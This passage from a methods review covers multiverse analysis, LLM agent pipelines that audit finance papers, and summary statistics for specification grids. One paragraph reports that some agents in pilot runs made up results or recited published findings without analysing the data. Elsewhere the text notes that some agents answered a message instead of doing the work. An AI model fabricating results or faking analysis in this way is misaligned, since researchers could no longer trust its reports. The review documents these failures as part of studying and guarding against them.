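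Before any agent estimates an alternative specification, the auditor chooses one method of calculating p-values for the whole grid. Different methods can put the same estimate on either side of a significance threshold, so choosing one afterwards would make it easy to bias the result. The method depends on how the experiment assigned the treatment. In two of the experiments, the US Securities and Exchange Commission applied a new trading rule to selected stocks only. For nearly all the papers on these pilots, the agents reassign the rule to stocks many times under the original procedure and count how often the fake assignments give an estimate as large as the real one. For state laws, the usual method is a *wild cluster bootstrap*, because firms in the same state tend to have correlated outcomes and there are few states. It re-estimates the model many times while randomly flipping the signs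 of the errors for all the firms in a state together.

Finally, one agent writes and runs the code for the grid, and another audits it and recalculates three specifications drawn at random. In the first round, the audits found errors that made the estimates unreliable in 49 papers, and serious but less severe problems in 186. Within four rounds, the agents fixed all the errors that made estimates unreliable. They left 108 serious findings open in 69 papers, and 14 of these findings could change estimates. The recalculation mostly guards against widespread errors. If a mistake affects 5% of the specifications, three random draws have only a 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% chance of catching it, so the auditor would usually have to spot it by reading the code.

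### Why the auditor rejects a common regression

Many of these papers study laws that states adopted in different years, which is called *staggered adoption*. The traditional analysis compares the change in a state that has just adopted the law with the change in other states over the same period. This gives the wrong answer when some of those other states already have the law. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the law raises an outcome by 1 in its first year and by 3 in its second, and nothing else changes.

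| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| State B (law from year 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From year 1 to year 2, the outcome rises by 1 in A and stays flat in B. The difference of 1 is the law's true first-year effect. From year 2 to year 3, B adopts the law and its outcome rises by 1. But A's outcome rises by 2 because its own law is still taking effect, so using A as the comparison gives 1 − 2 = −1. The usual regression, called *two-way fixed effects* because it allows for a separate level in each state and each year, averages the two comparisons and returns 0, even though the law raised the outcome in both states.

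If the effect had stayed at 1, both comparisons would have given 1 and the regression would have been right. The regression is an invalid option because analysts usually can't assume that an effect stays constant, and newer estimators avoid the bad comparisons. Three of these estimators can replace it in the grid. Including the old regression in a multiverse would make its error look like uncertainty about the law's effect.

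### Which agents may not see results

An agent can let the data influence its choice of analysis as easily as a person can, a problem Gelman and Loken call the "garden of forking paths". Gao and Xiao therefore restrict what each agent may do or read.

| Agent's task | What it may not do | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and review the data | Run any regression of an outcome on the treatment | It could clean the data until the published effect appeared |
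| Reproduce the main estimate | Choose between readings of the paper by how close the result comes | It could match the number for the wrong reason |
| Audit a failed reproduction | Estimate a correction before writing down the error and the evidence for it | It could find only the errors that help |
| List the choices | Read the auditor's ratings | It could list only options likely to pass |
| Rate options and build the grid | See estimates from the grid, since none exist yet | It could choose the set for its results |
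| Any task | Read critiques or replications of the paper | It could copy someone else's verdict |

These rules make it harder to choose specifications by their results, but they leave some gaps. The choice auditor reads the published and reproduced estimates before it builds the grid, so it may be able to guess which options would weaken the published claim. The models were also probably trained on most of these papers and on critiques of some of them, and Gao and Xiao have no test for whether an agent is remembering or analysing.

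Gao and Xiao also ran each paper only once, with a single choice auditor. Unlike the panel that Heyman and colleagues used, a single auditor cannot show where raters would disagree. Nobody yet knows how much their grids would change with a different auditor.

The pipeline still needed people. Gao and Xiao restarted a stage in 91 of the 324 runs, mostly after a usage limit, a crash or the end of a session. They settled a few disputed cases themselves and threw out two grids because the agents had replied to a message instead of doing the work.

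### Letting agents write whole analyses

Agents can also each analyse the data however they like, much as the human teams did in the red-card project, instead of filling in a grid. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand, and let it make the remaining analysis choices. They used four language models and three datasets, one of them the red-card data, and varied the *persona*, a prior belief or role assigned to the agent in its instructions. Each agent had up to 250 messages or 60 minutes to write its code and a report.

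Some agents in the pilot runs reported results they had made up, and others recited the published red-card findings without analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another agent read the full transcript of each run and check the reported numbers against what the code had produced. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The rejection rate ranged from 18% to 48% across the four models.

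Each run in Miao, Pritchard and Zou's *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) has ten rounds, and the agent tries ten specifications in each round. The system logs all 100, including the ones the agent abandons. Human analysts rarely keep such a record. On the question of immigration and support for the welfare state, Miao and colleagues collected over 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed quality control and review.

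Their reviewing agent judges each analysis from a structured summary of details such as the outcome, sample, controls and model. When they checked it on 40 analyses, it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 28. The humans often disagreed with one another too, so screening is another judgment call about which analyses belong in the set.

The clear advantage of this approach is that nobody has to foresee the choices. However, the agents see the results of every earlier round before they decide what to try next, which Gao and Xiao forbid. In a grid, all the options for a varied choice start out in the same number of specifications. In a log of free exploration, an option may be common because it is sensible, because the model habitually uses it, or because it gave an appealing answer in the previous round. The log is a good record of what the agents tried, but the share of specifications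 on each side doesn't mean the same thing as it does in a grid.

### Recovering the choices from finished code

Free exploration produces many unorganised scripts. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool designed to recover the choices in such scripts without a list prepared in advance, by running language models through a fixed series of steps.

1. The model divides each script into lines that carry an analytic decision and lines that don't, such as those that draw plots. It then links each decision to the sentences in the write-up that describe it.
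2. It merges decisions that different analysts worded differently. Two decisions count as the same option if swapping them would leave the analysis unchanged. When in doubt, it keeps them apart, because a wrong merge would invent agreement.
3. It groups the options into choices by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in one script. If so, they belong to different choices. If not, they are rival options at the same choice.

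For example, dropping the players who have no skin-tone rating and filling in the missing ratings are rival choices, because an analyst would not do both in the same main analysis. But an analyst could easily drop those players and also control for players' positions on the field, so those choices are compatible.

Balaji and colleagues tried this on 223 analyses of the red-card data. Agents in the study by Bertran and colleagues wrote 204 of them, and human teams in the original project wrote the other 19. The tool found 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis, and reduced them to 317 choices with 777 options in total. Most choices came up in only a few analyses.

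Balaji and colleagues identify the choices worth debating by calculating each choice's *effective number of options*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the options' squared shares. An even split between two options gives 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. Seventeen choices scored above 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses, few enough for a person to review.

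About 7–9% of the decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the write-up, though in one comparison, using a different model to read them roughly doubled that figure. From the text alone, the tool recovered only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' analyses and about 53% in the human ones, presumably because the text mentions many decisions too vaguely to identify them. A multiverse built from published methods sections will therefore probably miss many of the choices behind the results.

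The count of 317 is not very stable. Repeated runs of the grouping step on identical input gave about 281 to 317 choices. The common choices were much more stable, and all 40 that appeared in more than ten analyses in one full run of the tool reappeared in a second run. Three human raters also noticed that some choices combined two questions, such as which variables to include and how to transform them.

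### What fixed lists leave out

Bertran and colleagues had sorted the decisions in the same analyses into a fixed list of 21 categories, but a third of 1,120 items fitted none of them. Balaji and colleagues compared their results with a shorter list of 11 decisions from that study. They recovered at least 91% of the shorter list, but 60% of the choices that came up most often in the analyses had no counterpart on it. More than half of the analyses involved several of these missing choices.

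Some of these gaps are harmless. One example from Balaji and colleagues is code that suppresses all warning messages, which may hide a problem but doesn't itself change an estimate. They also tried to use the choices made in an analysis to predict whether it would support the hypothesis. The 17 contested choices explained about 26% of the variance in held-out analyses, and a larger set of 36 choices explained 29%. Rare choices may therefore add little, although this test can't assess those that only a handful of analyses faced.

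The choice most strongly associated with the verdict was how to calculate the standard errors. Gao and Xiao never vary this within a grid, because the auditor chooses the method of inference beforehand. This is reasonable because the right method follows from how the experiment assigned the treatment. But if the auditor chooses the wrong method, every specification in the grid has the same flaw.

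ForkSCOPE has limits too. It can only find choices that somebody made, and a single language model wrote 204 of the 223 analyses. It also doesn't establish which options are defensible or run new combinations of them, though a program like Boba could use its output once someone has judged the options. To discourage people from picking options to get the result they want, the tool's display shows how much each choice matters but not the direction in which each option moves the result.

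### Why nobody runs every specification

The median paper in Gao and Xiao's study had 26 choices and 215 options, or slightly more than eight per choice. Eight options at each choice make 8²⁶ combinations, about 3 × 10²³. A computer running a million specifications a second would need roughly ten billion years. Removing the invalid fifth of the options still leaves more than 10²⁰ combinations, and even two options per choice would give 67 million. The true number is lower because some choices have far more options than others and some combinations clash, but it is hardly low enough to run them all.

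By comparison, the median grid has 192 specifications. It covers every combination of about six choices and keeps roughly 20 others fixed. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that each grid is a subset of the defensible specifications. Because the auditor picked the subset deliberately rather than at random, no formula extends its results to the specifications outside it. The grids probably overstate the support for many papers' claims, because the auditor left 83% of the fixed choices at the paper's own option, and among the claims that the agents could reproduce, support fell as specifications moved further from the paper's own.

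An analyst could instead sample specifications by picking a random option at each choice and discarding incompatible combinations. If a quarter of all specifications support a claim, the standard error of the share in a random sample of n specifications is √(0.25 × 0.75/n), or about 3.1 percentage points for 192 specifications and 1.4 for 1,000. The size of the full set hardly matters, so 1,000 draws estimate the share about as precisely for 10²³ specifications as for a million.

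The formula requires independent draws. Miao and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they treat their logged specifications as a sample. But those 4,392 specifications came from only about 60 runs, and within each run the later rounds built on the earlier ones. If the results within a run had a correlation of just 0.1 (an illustrative value), the 4,392 specifications would carry about as much information as 540 independent ones.

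Random sampling also makes weak options harder to avoid. If a third of the options at each of 26 choices are questionable, a random specification will contain about nine of them, and only about one in 38,000 will contain none. Del Giudice and Gangestad object to mixing better and worse options, and random sampling does this on a much larger scale. Analysts who sample at random should first cut the list to options they would defend. Varying only six choices at least keeps most of each specification sensible and shows exactly how those six interact.

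Having agents list more options doesn't solve this. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a meaningful effect. The study used an expert-validated set of options from BLADE, a benchmark for AI data analysis, instead of having agents generate them.

### Time and money

| Work | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Xiao's pipeline | One paper, from finding the data to the final report | About 22 hours, 88 agents and 126 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) |
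| A run by Miao and colleagues | 100 specifications | About 15 minutes and $1.68 |
| The full immigration set by Miao and colleagues | 4,392 specifications after review | About $100 |
| ForkSCOPE | The choices behind 223 analyses | $804 |

The figures for Gao and Xiao are medians, and the hours and tokens were measured on ten sampled runs. Many of the 88 agents only ran the scripts that check the files. For comparison, Gao and Xiao cite a project in which human teams took an average of 13 working days to reproduce an article and check its robustness, even with the original data and code. ForkSCOPE, which works out what a set of analyses did, cost about $3.60 per analysis, roughly twice what Miao and colleagues paid for a run that produced 100 specifications.

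Gao and Xiao's biggest obstacle was access to data. They took 337 entries from an existing database of natural-experiment papers, and 136 did not get through the pipeline. Of those, 83 failed because the data were restricted, hand-collected or otherwise unavailable to the team.

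## Describing the distribution of results

The median grid in Gao and Xiao's finance study gives 192 estimates and 192 p-values for a single claim. That is too many to judge by reading through them, so analysts plot the estimates or reduce them to a few summary numbers. Each summary number omits some information about the results, and two claims with nearly the same score can have quite different problems.

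### How to read a specification curve

A specification curve has two panels, and each column across them is one specification. The upper panel shows each specification's estimate as a dot, from the smallest on the left to the largest on the right. The lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark in the column of every specification that uses it.

The table below shows a small specification curve as numbers. In this invented example, a study reports a positive effect after using a full questionnaire, keeping outliers and fitting model A. Each choice has one alternative, which makes eight specifications. The published estimate is number 8, and every estimate has a standard error of 0.10.

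| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| p-value | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Full questionnaire | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Short questionnaire | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Outliers kept | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Outliers dropped | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |
| Model A | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
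| Model B | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |

Sorting any set of numbers produces an upward slope, so the slope is uninformative. It is more useful to look at where the estimates cross zero and how far apart the two ends are. In the lower panel, marks that bunch at one end of a row indicate a choice that affects the estimate. All the marks for the full questionnaire are on the right and all those for the short one are on the left, so the choice of questionnaire affects the estimate a great deal. The marks for outliers alternate along the whole row, so that choice moves the estimate only a little.

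Most published curves also show uncertainty, with a vertical bar or a colour for each estimate. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a finding that news outlets cover China more when their countries trade more with it. All 144 estimates were positive, but some of their intervals included zero, which a plot of the estimates alone would not show. The paper also recommends reporting specifications that fail to run, which analysts usually leave out without comment.

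Large curves are harder to read. The hurricane set has 1,728 specifications, so Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. Those 100 extremes are a third of the dots but only about 6% of the full set, so a reader judging by eye would greatly overestimate how common extreme results are.

Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, point out that each added choice with two options doubles the number of dots. They find it hard to connect an estimate with its options even in a curve of 144 specifications. Combinations are harder still to spot, because each row shows only one option. They propose using a tree instead. A program finds the option that best separates high estimates from low ones, splits the set there, repeats this within each part, and then removes the splits that explain little. For a reduced hurricane set of 144 specifications,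 a tree with ten end groups accounted for 91% of the variance in the estimates. Only one group was consistently negative. It combined linear regression, the logarithm of damage, no control for year, and a simple male-or-female coding of names. A specification curve contains the same information, but it is harder to find there. Choices with little influence disappear from the tree, so the paper still needs a full list of them.

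### Summary numbers and what they hide

| Summary | How to calculate it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The smallest and largest estimates | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| Median estimate | The middle estimate | 0.11 |
| Share with the claimed sign | The fraction of estimates on the claimed side of zero | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Share supported | The fraction with the claimed sign and a p-value below a threshold, here 0.10 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
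| Median signed z | The middle z-statistic, counted as positive when the estimate has the claimed sign | 1.1 |
| Change in share supported across a choice | The highest share under any of its options minus the lowest | 75 points for the questionnaire, 25 each for outliers and model |

The range depends only on the two most extreme specifications, which may well be the two worst. Adding specifications can widen the range but never narrow it, so a more thorough analyst will tend to report a wider one. The *vibration ratio*, the largest estimate divided by the smallest, has the same problem and makes no sense when the estimates fall on both sides of zero (here it would be −12). Some older methods were just as sensitive to single specifications. Edward Leamer's version of extreme bounds analysis, as Simonsohn and colleagues describe it, counts a relationship as robust only if it is significant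 in every model.

The median estimate isn't affected by a few odd specifications, but it can be a value that no specification produced. In the example, the short questionnaire gives estimates up to 0.08 and the full one gives estimates from 0.14, so the median of 0.11 falls between the two groups. The median is also meaningless if the estimates are in different units, for example if half the specifications measure an effect in dollars and half in logarithms.

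The share of estimates with the claimed sign ignores their size and precision, so an estimate of 0.02 counts as much as one of 0.24. It is also wrong to compare a share of 88% with the 50% one might expect by chance, because the specifications reuse the same data and their estimates therefore tend to have the same sign. Even with no true effect, one dataset could easily give nearly all positive estimates and another nearly all negative ones.

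The share supported adds a test of significance. For N specifications with estimates bᵢ and two-sided p-values pᵢ, Gao and Xiao define it as

S = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1{bᵢ has the claimed sign} × 1{pᵢ < 0.10}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The two conditions together amount to a one-sided test at the 5% level. If there were no effect and the p-values were accurate, the share would therefore average 5% over many datasets, though it could be far higher or lower in any one of them. They leave out specifications that fail to run and those with options that change the estimand.

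The obvious weakness is the threshold. In the example, a p-value of 0.07 counts fully and one of 0.16 counts for nothing. Moving the threshold to 0.05 would cut the share from three in eight to two. A near miss and a reversal also count the same. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a similar pipeline on ten papers from a management journal, using the authors' own data and a threshold of 0.05. Three of the ten had almost no support, including these two:

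- In Paper C, 3% of specifications supported the claim, but 95% had the published sign, and the median estimate was about 1.2 times the published one. The original analysis had understated the uncertainty, because the treatment applied to whole areas and the standard errors treated smaller units as separate cases.
- In Paper E, no specification supported the claim, and 78% had the opposite sign. The published estimate came entirely from comparisons with places that already had the treatment, the same flaw as in the staggered-adoption example.

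Paper C probably needs more data, and Paper E needs a different conclusion, but a reader who saw only 3% and 0% would think the two papers had the same problem.

The median signed z avoids the sharp threshold. Each specification gets

zᵢ = sᵢ × Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ/2)

where sᵢ is 1 if the estimate has the claimed sign and −1 if it has the opposite one, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A p-value of 0.10 becomes 1.645 or −1.645, depending on the sign. Gao and Xiao treat any p-value below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so that a reported p-value of zero doesn't give an infinite z. This measure can separate claims that all have a share supported of zero, and it works across different units. But it gives no idea of how large the effect is, because a trivial effect in a huge sample can have an enormous z.

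The change in share supported across a choice shows which decisions are worth arguing about, but it can miss choices that matter only in combination. Suppose a claim holds when an analyst changes both the sample and the model or neither, and fails when the analyst changes just one. Each option then has a share of 50%, so both choices show a change of zero even though together they determine whether the claim holds.

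Given these weaknesses, it makes sense to report several summary numbers and show where the authors' main estimate falls in the distribution. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) is a good example. Of its 200 estimates, 198 were negative, with a median of −0.53 and a range from −1.51 to 0.10. The main estimate of −0.47 was at the 62nd percentile, slightly weaker than the median. The authors chose not to count how many estimates were significant because the specifications depend so heavily on one another.

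### Why a share is not a probability

The share supported depends on how finely the options are divided, which is one reason not to read a share of 38% as a 38% chance that the claim is true. If the analyst in the example adds another short questionnaire that works just as badly as the first, the set grows to 12 specifications and the share drops from 38% to 25%, even though the analyst has learned almost nothing new about the effect.

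Analysts often draw the estimates as a smooth hump, which looks like a probability distribution. The peak only marks where the most specifications landed, and the most common estimate is no more likely to be correct than any other. Linde and colleagues borrow the term "illusion of probability" for the mistake of thinking it is. They therefore plot every estimate in their tree as a separate dot, so that readers treat each one as a possible result regardless of how many others are near it.

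If someone had grounds to think that exactly one of the eight specifications was right, and that each was equally likely to be the right one, then 38% would be the chance that the right specification gives a significant result in these data. It would not be the chance that the claim is true. If the effect is real but the sample is small, each valid specification might have only a 40% chance of reaching significance. Over many such datasets, an average of 40% of the specifications would then support the claim, even though it was true in all of them.

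A high share can also mislead, since every specification may have the same flaw. In Paper J of the ten-paper study, 91 of 192 specifications (47%) supported the claim. Gao and Xiao then applied a *placebo test*, which checks for the effect before it could have occurred. Finding one suggests that the treated and untreated groups already differed for some other reason. All but one of the 91 supporting specifications failed the test. The share supported could not reveal this problem because it is based only on signs and p-values.

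### What the agents found in 324 finance papers

Gao and Xiao ran 324 finance and accounting papers through their pipeline. Of these, 306 claim an effect in a particular direction, 16 report no effect, and two are unclear. The grids contain 62,409 usable specifications. For the 304 directional claims that Gao and Xiao compare, the mean share of specifications supporting the claim was 25% and the median was 15%. The share was zero for 71 claims (23%). Twelve of the 306 directional claims held in every specification and 59 held in at least half, which is why the mean is so far above the median.

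The direction of the effect held up much better than its significance. On average, 68% of a claim's specifications had the published sign. Pooling all the specifications of directional claims gives this breakdown:

| Result of the specification | Share |
|---|---|
| Published sign, p below 0.10 | 25% |
| Published sign, p of 0.10 or more | 43% |
| Opposite sign | 32% |

Most of the unsupportive specifications gave results in the claimed direction that were too weak to count as support. For the median claim, the median signed z was 0.70, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.48. But for 27% of the claims, the median specification had the opposite sign.

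The mean share of 25% depends on the cutoff, falling to 11% at 0.01 and rising to 50% at 0.50. It is better judged against the share expected without an effect, which should be about 5%. The 16 papers that reported no effect came close to this, with a mean share of 7%. As a group, the directional claims had a clearly higher share, although many individual ones did not.

Some of the low support comes from the data. The agents had to rebuild the data for nearly every paper, and in 77 cases they used a substitute for at least one source. Gao and Xiao count a main estimate as reproduced if it has the published sign, has a p-value of at most 0.10 under the paper's own method, and is within 25% of the published figure (or, in linear models, differs from it by less than 0.10 standard deviations of the outcome). The agents reproduced 128 of 305 claims, or 42%. The mean share supported was 41% for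 reproduced claims and 14% for the others.

The other 58% of published estimates may still be correct. The agents reproduced 15 of 18 estimates when they had the authors' data or code, and 39% when they had neither. In 87% of the failures with known sample sizes, the sample size differed from the published one by more than 1%, so the agents were often analysing somewhat different data. For those papers, a share of 14% reflects both the analysis choices and a bad starting point.

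The 41% for reproduced claims is therefore a better guide to how much the choices matter, but it is also biased. A claim had to be significant in the rebuilt data to count as reproduced, which favours strong results and results helped by chance.

In the ten-paper study, the agents had the authors' data and reproduced every main estimate. Taking the first result where a paper had two, the mean share supported is about 26% and the median is about 14%. These figures are very close to those of the finance study, although the threshold was stricter. Gao and Xiao did not draw the ten papers as one random sample, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that rebuilt data is not the only reason for the low support in finance.

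The scores also vary in sensible ways that would be unlikely if the agents' results were mostly noise. Comparing papers on the same natural experiment, Gao and Xiao found that the share supported was about 20 percentage points higher when the published t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 2.7 times as large. This is expected, because a result far above the threshold can lose some strength and still pass. Claims about the direct effect of an event, such as the effect of a short-selling rule on short selling, averaged 65%, compared with 26% for claims one step further down the causal chain, though only eight claims were direct.

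They also checked whether claims were weaker when many papers reused the same experiment, since more papers mean more chances for a false positive. They found no such difference between experiments. Within an experiment, claims preceded by more papers scored somewhat lower on the share with the published sign and on the median signed z, but the difference in the share supported was not significant.

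### When one choice decides the result

Gao and Xiao say that a choice determines the result if switching from one of its options to another lowers the share of specifications supporting the claim from 50% or more to 10% or less. This happened for 50 of the 306 directional claims (16%). It could not happen for 83 claims, which held in every specification or in none, so the rate among the remaining 223 is 22%.

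Their illustration, which they call Paper A, studies a state law adopted at different dates. The auditor rejected the paper's own fixed-effects regression because of this staggered adoption, and the grid used three newer estimators instead:

| Estimator | What it does | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Predicts what would have happened without the law from places and years that did not have it | 100% |
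| Stacked | Builds a separate comparison for each adoption date and then combines them | 81% |
| Group-time | Estimates an effect for each adoption group in each period and then averages them | 2% |

Paper A's overall share supported is 61%, which is the average across the three estimators but doesn't describe the results from any of them. No other choice moved the share by more than 17 percentage points. The useful finding is that the claim depends on the estimator, and the next step would be to find out why. The estimators might weight states and years differently, or one might be less precise. The share supported isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Gao and Xiao picked this paper by hand from a set of clear cases, so such an extreme split is probably unusual.

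Some difference between options will arise by chance, particularly since analysts look for the largest one. To measure how much, Gao and Xiao shuffled the labels of one choice at a time among specifications that were otherwise the same. In the median paper, the most influential choice changed the share of specifications supporting the result by 23 percentage points with the real labels and by 7 with shuffled ones. With shuffled labels, almost no choice decided a result.

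The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice more often than any other, in 21% of the papers where any choice mattered. Varying it moved the share supported by 17 points on average, compared with 18 points for choices about the estimator and 7 for the treatment of outliers, a standard item in robustness checks.

### Why ordinary robustness tables flatter a claim

Most empirical papers include a robustness table, which shows how the main result changes when one choice is changed at a time. One column might drop the outliers, and the next might keep them but use a different model. These tables are useful, but they only cover specifications close to the main one.

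In the invented example, the published estimate is 0.24. Dropping outliers lowers it to 0.20 and switching to model B lowers it to 0.18, and both are still significant at the 0.10 level. An author could truthfully report that the result is robust to either change alone. Making both changes lowers the estimate to 0.14, which is no longer significant (p = 0.16). Two of the three specifications that differ from the published one in a single choice support the claim, but none of the four that differ in two or three choices does.

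The number of specifications that a one-at-a-time table leaves out grows quickly as choices are added. In a grid of 192 specifications, built from four choices with two options, one with three and one with four, only nine differ from the paper's own specification in exactly one choice. A complete one-at-a-time table would show those nine and the paper's own, and leave out the other 182.

Gao and Xiao measured how support changes with distance from the original specification for the 267 directional claims whose original specification they could identify. Where they had companion grids, they used them to restore the original authors' options that the auditor had left out. The table gives the mean share supported.

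| Claims | Paper's own specification | One choice changed | Two changed | Three or more changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced (114) | 81% | 64% | 57% | 47% |
| Not reproduced (152) | 14% | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| All (267, including one that could not be classified) | 43% | 36% | 34% | 28% |

For reproduced claims, 64% of specifications with a single change support the claim, compared with 47% of those in the outer part of the grid. The outer part contains 82% of the specifications in the companion grids.

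The first figure is 81% instead of 100% mainly because the grid calculates p-values differently. To count as reproduced, a result had to be significant under the paper's own method, which was sometimes less strict than the auditor's. Some of the drop from 81% to 64% is to be expected because these claims were included for having worked under their own specification, just as students picked for one high exam score tend to do a little worse on the next. The drop from 64% to 47% is more informative.

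That decline may occur because authors tend to publish a specification that favours their claim, whether or not they searched for one. It may also occur because specifications with many changes are noisier or less suited to the question. We can't distinguish these explanations using the grids, but options of doubtful quality don't seem to be the main problem. When Gao and Xiao kept only specifications whose varied options were all rated valid, the mean share that supported the claim was 23%, compared with 24% for all specifications of the same papers.

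### Options the auditor removed and choices the authors never mention

The auditor's exclusion of options the authors had used explains a small part of the low support for claims, on average. The companion grids restore those options, which addresses an author's possible objection that the auditor excluded the right way to analyse a claim. Among the 251 directional claims with a companion grid, restoring the options raised the mean share of specifications supporting the claim from 23% to 26%. The mean share was 28% among specifications that use every restored option.

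The companion grid keeps the auditor's method for calculating p-values, so it only partly restores the authors' analysis and doesn't address disagreements about standard errors. The increase in support is also not necessarily a correction in the authors' favour, because the auditor had rated 507 of the 633 restored options invalid, and an option's bias can itself raise support for a claim.

Gao and Xiao also checked whether the papers included warnings about the choices that most threatened each claim. After the grid had run, an agent picked out these choices and searched the paper for any discussion of them. It classified 1,855 choices.

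| What the agent found in the paper | Share of the riskiest choices |
|---|---|
| No mention of the choice | 42% |
| A discussion that omits the option that changes the result | 27% |
| A testable statement that did not hold in the rebuilt data | 18% |
| A reason or a check for the authors' option | 7% |
| A mention that treats the choice as minor | 5% |

This is not evidence that authors hid anything, because they may never have run the alternatives, whereas the agent knew the grid's results when it picked the choices. Some of the estimators also appeared after the papers did, though leaving out older papers' choices about staggered adoption only lowers the share of unmentioned choices to 41%. A second agent, using a different model, reviewed 116 of the choices and found that 34% were unmentioned, compared with the first agent's 42% for the same choices. The 18% figure calls for more caution,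 because a statement can be true of the authors' data but false in the agents' version of it.

The typical paper gives readers little help in finding the analytic choices that matter most. Robustness tables cannot make up for this, because authors can vary only the choices they have noticed.

### How much depends on a single run

All these numbers come from one run per paper with one auditor. Gao and Xiao report that the share supported has a split-half reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. They randomly split the options of one choice in each grid in half and checked whether claims that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. But both halves come from the same auditor's grid, so the test doesn't show whether another auditor would have built a similar one.

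In their ten-paper study, Gao and Xiao had a model from a different company repeat the whole process on the same papers without seeing the first results. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten. For one paper, the share supported was 10% in the first run and 46% in the second, because the second model left out a control for existing trends that the first had included in every specification. For another, the share was zero in the first run and 38% in the second, because the models used different methods to calculate p-values. The share supported for any single paper could therefore easily be off by tens of percentage points.

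Averaging over 304 claims reduces only the errors that differ from paper to paper. All the auditors in the finance study used the same model and the same rubric. If auditors with this setup tend to pick strict p-values, the scores will be too low throughout, and averaging over more papers would not correct that.

What the models retained from training could also have affected the results. An agent that retained a published critique might list exactly the options that weaken the claim, which would lower the share supported. One that retained only the paper might treat the authors' options as the natural ones and search less thoroughly for others, which would raise the share. There is no estimate of either effect.

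Running several models on each paper would at least show how much the grid depends on which model built it. Gao and Xiao recommend combining the choices that different models propose. Whenever they observed the second model overlooking an important choice, the claim looked more robust than in the first run.

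## Testing all the specifications together

Suppose 15% of the specifications support a claim, compared with the 5% expected on average if there is no effect. The effect may be real, or the higher share may be due to chance. To judge which is more likely, an analyst can run a *joint test* on the whole set of results, which here means estimating how often a dataset with no effect would produce a share of 15% or more.

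### Why the p-values are not separate pieces of evidence

*Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* reports 576 specifications for each effect and judges the number of significant results with a binomial test. This test treats each specification as if it were a separate experiment, with its own independent 5% chance of a false positive. In a subset of 192 specifications, significant results in about 8.3% of them are then enough to count as more than chance.

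But the specifications share their data, so sampling error that makes one significant tends to make others significant too. If the z-statistics of the 192 specifications had a correlation of 0.5 with one another (an illustrative value), the share would reach 8.3% in roughly 17% of datasets with no effect, rather than in 5%.

Combining the results causes the same trouble. *Stouffer's Z* adds up the z-statistics of K specifications and divides by the square root of K:

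Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K

If the specifications were independent and there were no effect, Z would have a variance of 1, and a normal table would give its p-value. If their average correlation is ρ, the variance is 1 + (K − 1)ρ. In the earlier invented example with eight specifications, the z-statistics add up to 8.8, so Z is 8.8/√8 ≈ 3.1, and the normal table gives a p-value of 0.002. With an average correlation of 0.8, however, the standard deviation of Z is √6.6 ≈ 2.6, and the p-value is about 0.23.

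*Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the R package specr, shows how large the error can be. The package's developers shuffled the outcome in a dataset of 1,000 rows, so that it was unrelated to the other variables, and ran 24 specifications. The average z-statistic was unremarkable, at about −1.1, but Stouffer's Z was −5.3. A value that extreme has a one-in-ten-million probability under a standard normal distribution. The joint test gave a p-value of 0.13.

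Steegen and colleagues suggested averaging the p-values, and they describe the result as the p-value of a hypothetical preregistered study that picked its specification at random from the set. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, object that this doesn't work when the estimates point in different directions. If one specification finds a positive effect with p = 0.01 and another finds a negative effect with p = 0.01, the average is 0.01, as if they agreed. The average z-statistic would be zero, which is more sensible. Comparing the average z with the normal table is also safe, because an average cannot vary more than a single z-statistic does, but this test can easily miss a real effect. In the example with eight specifications, the average z is 1.1, which gives a p-value of 0.27.

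Steegen and colleagues hold that a multiverse analysis doesn't produce a single value for the strength of the evidence, and they refuse to set a threshold on any of these numbers for calling an effect "robustly significant".

### Shuffling the treatment

Simonsohn and colleagues found it difficult to derive a formula for the joint p-value because the specifications are neither independent nor part of a single model. Instead, they create datasets with no effect, run the same specifications on them, and examine the results. For an experiment, the procedure is as follows.

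1. Shuffle the column that records who got which treatment, and leave every other column alone.
2. Run all the specifications on the shuffled data.
3. Reduce the results to one number, such as the median estimate.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.
5. Calculate the share of shuffled datasets whose number is at least as extreme as the one from the real data. This share is the p-value.

Shuffling breaks any link between treatment and outcome but keeps the skewed variables, the time trends and the overlap between specifications.

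Suppose six people take a memory test, and a researcher who expects naps to help picks three of them at random to nap first. There are three defensible ways to score the test.

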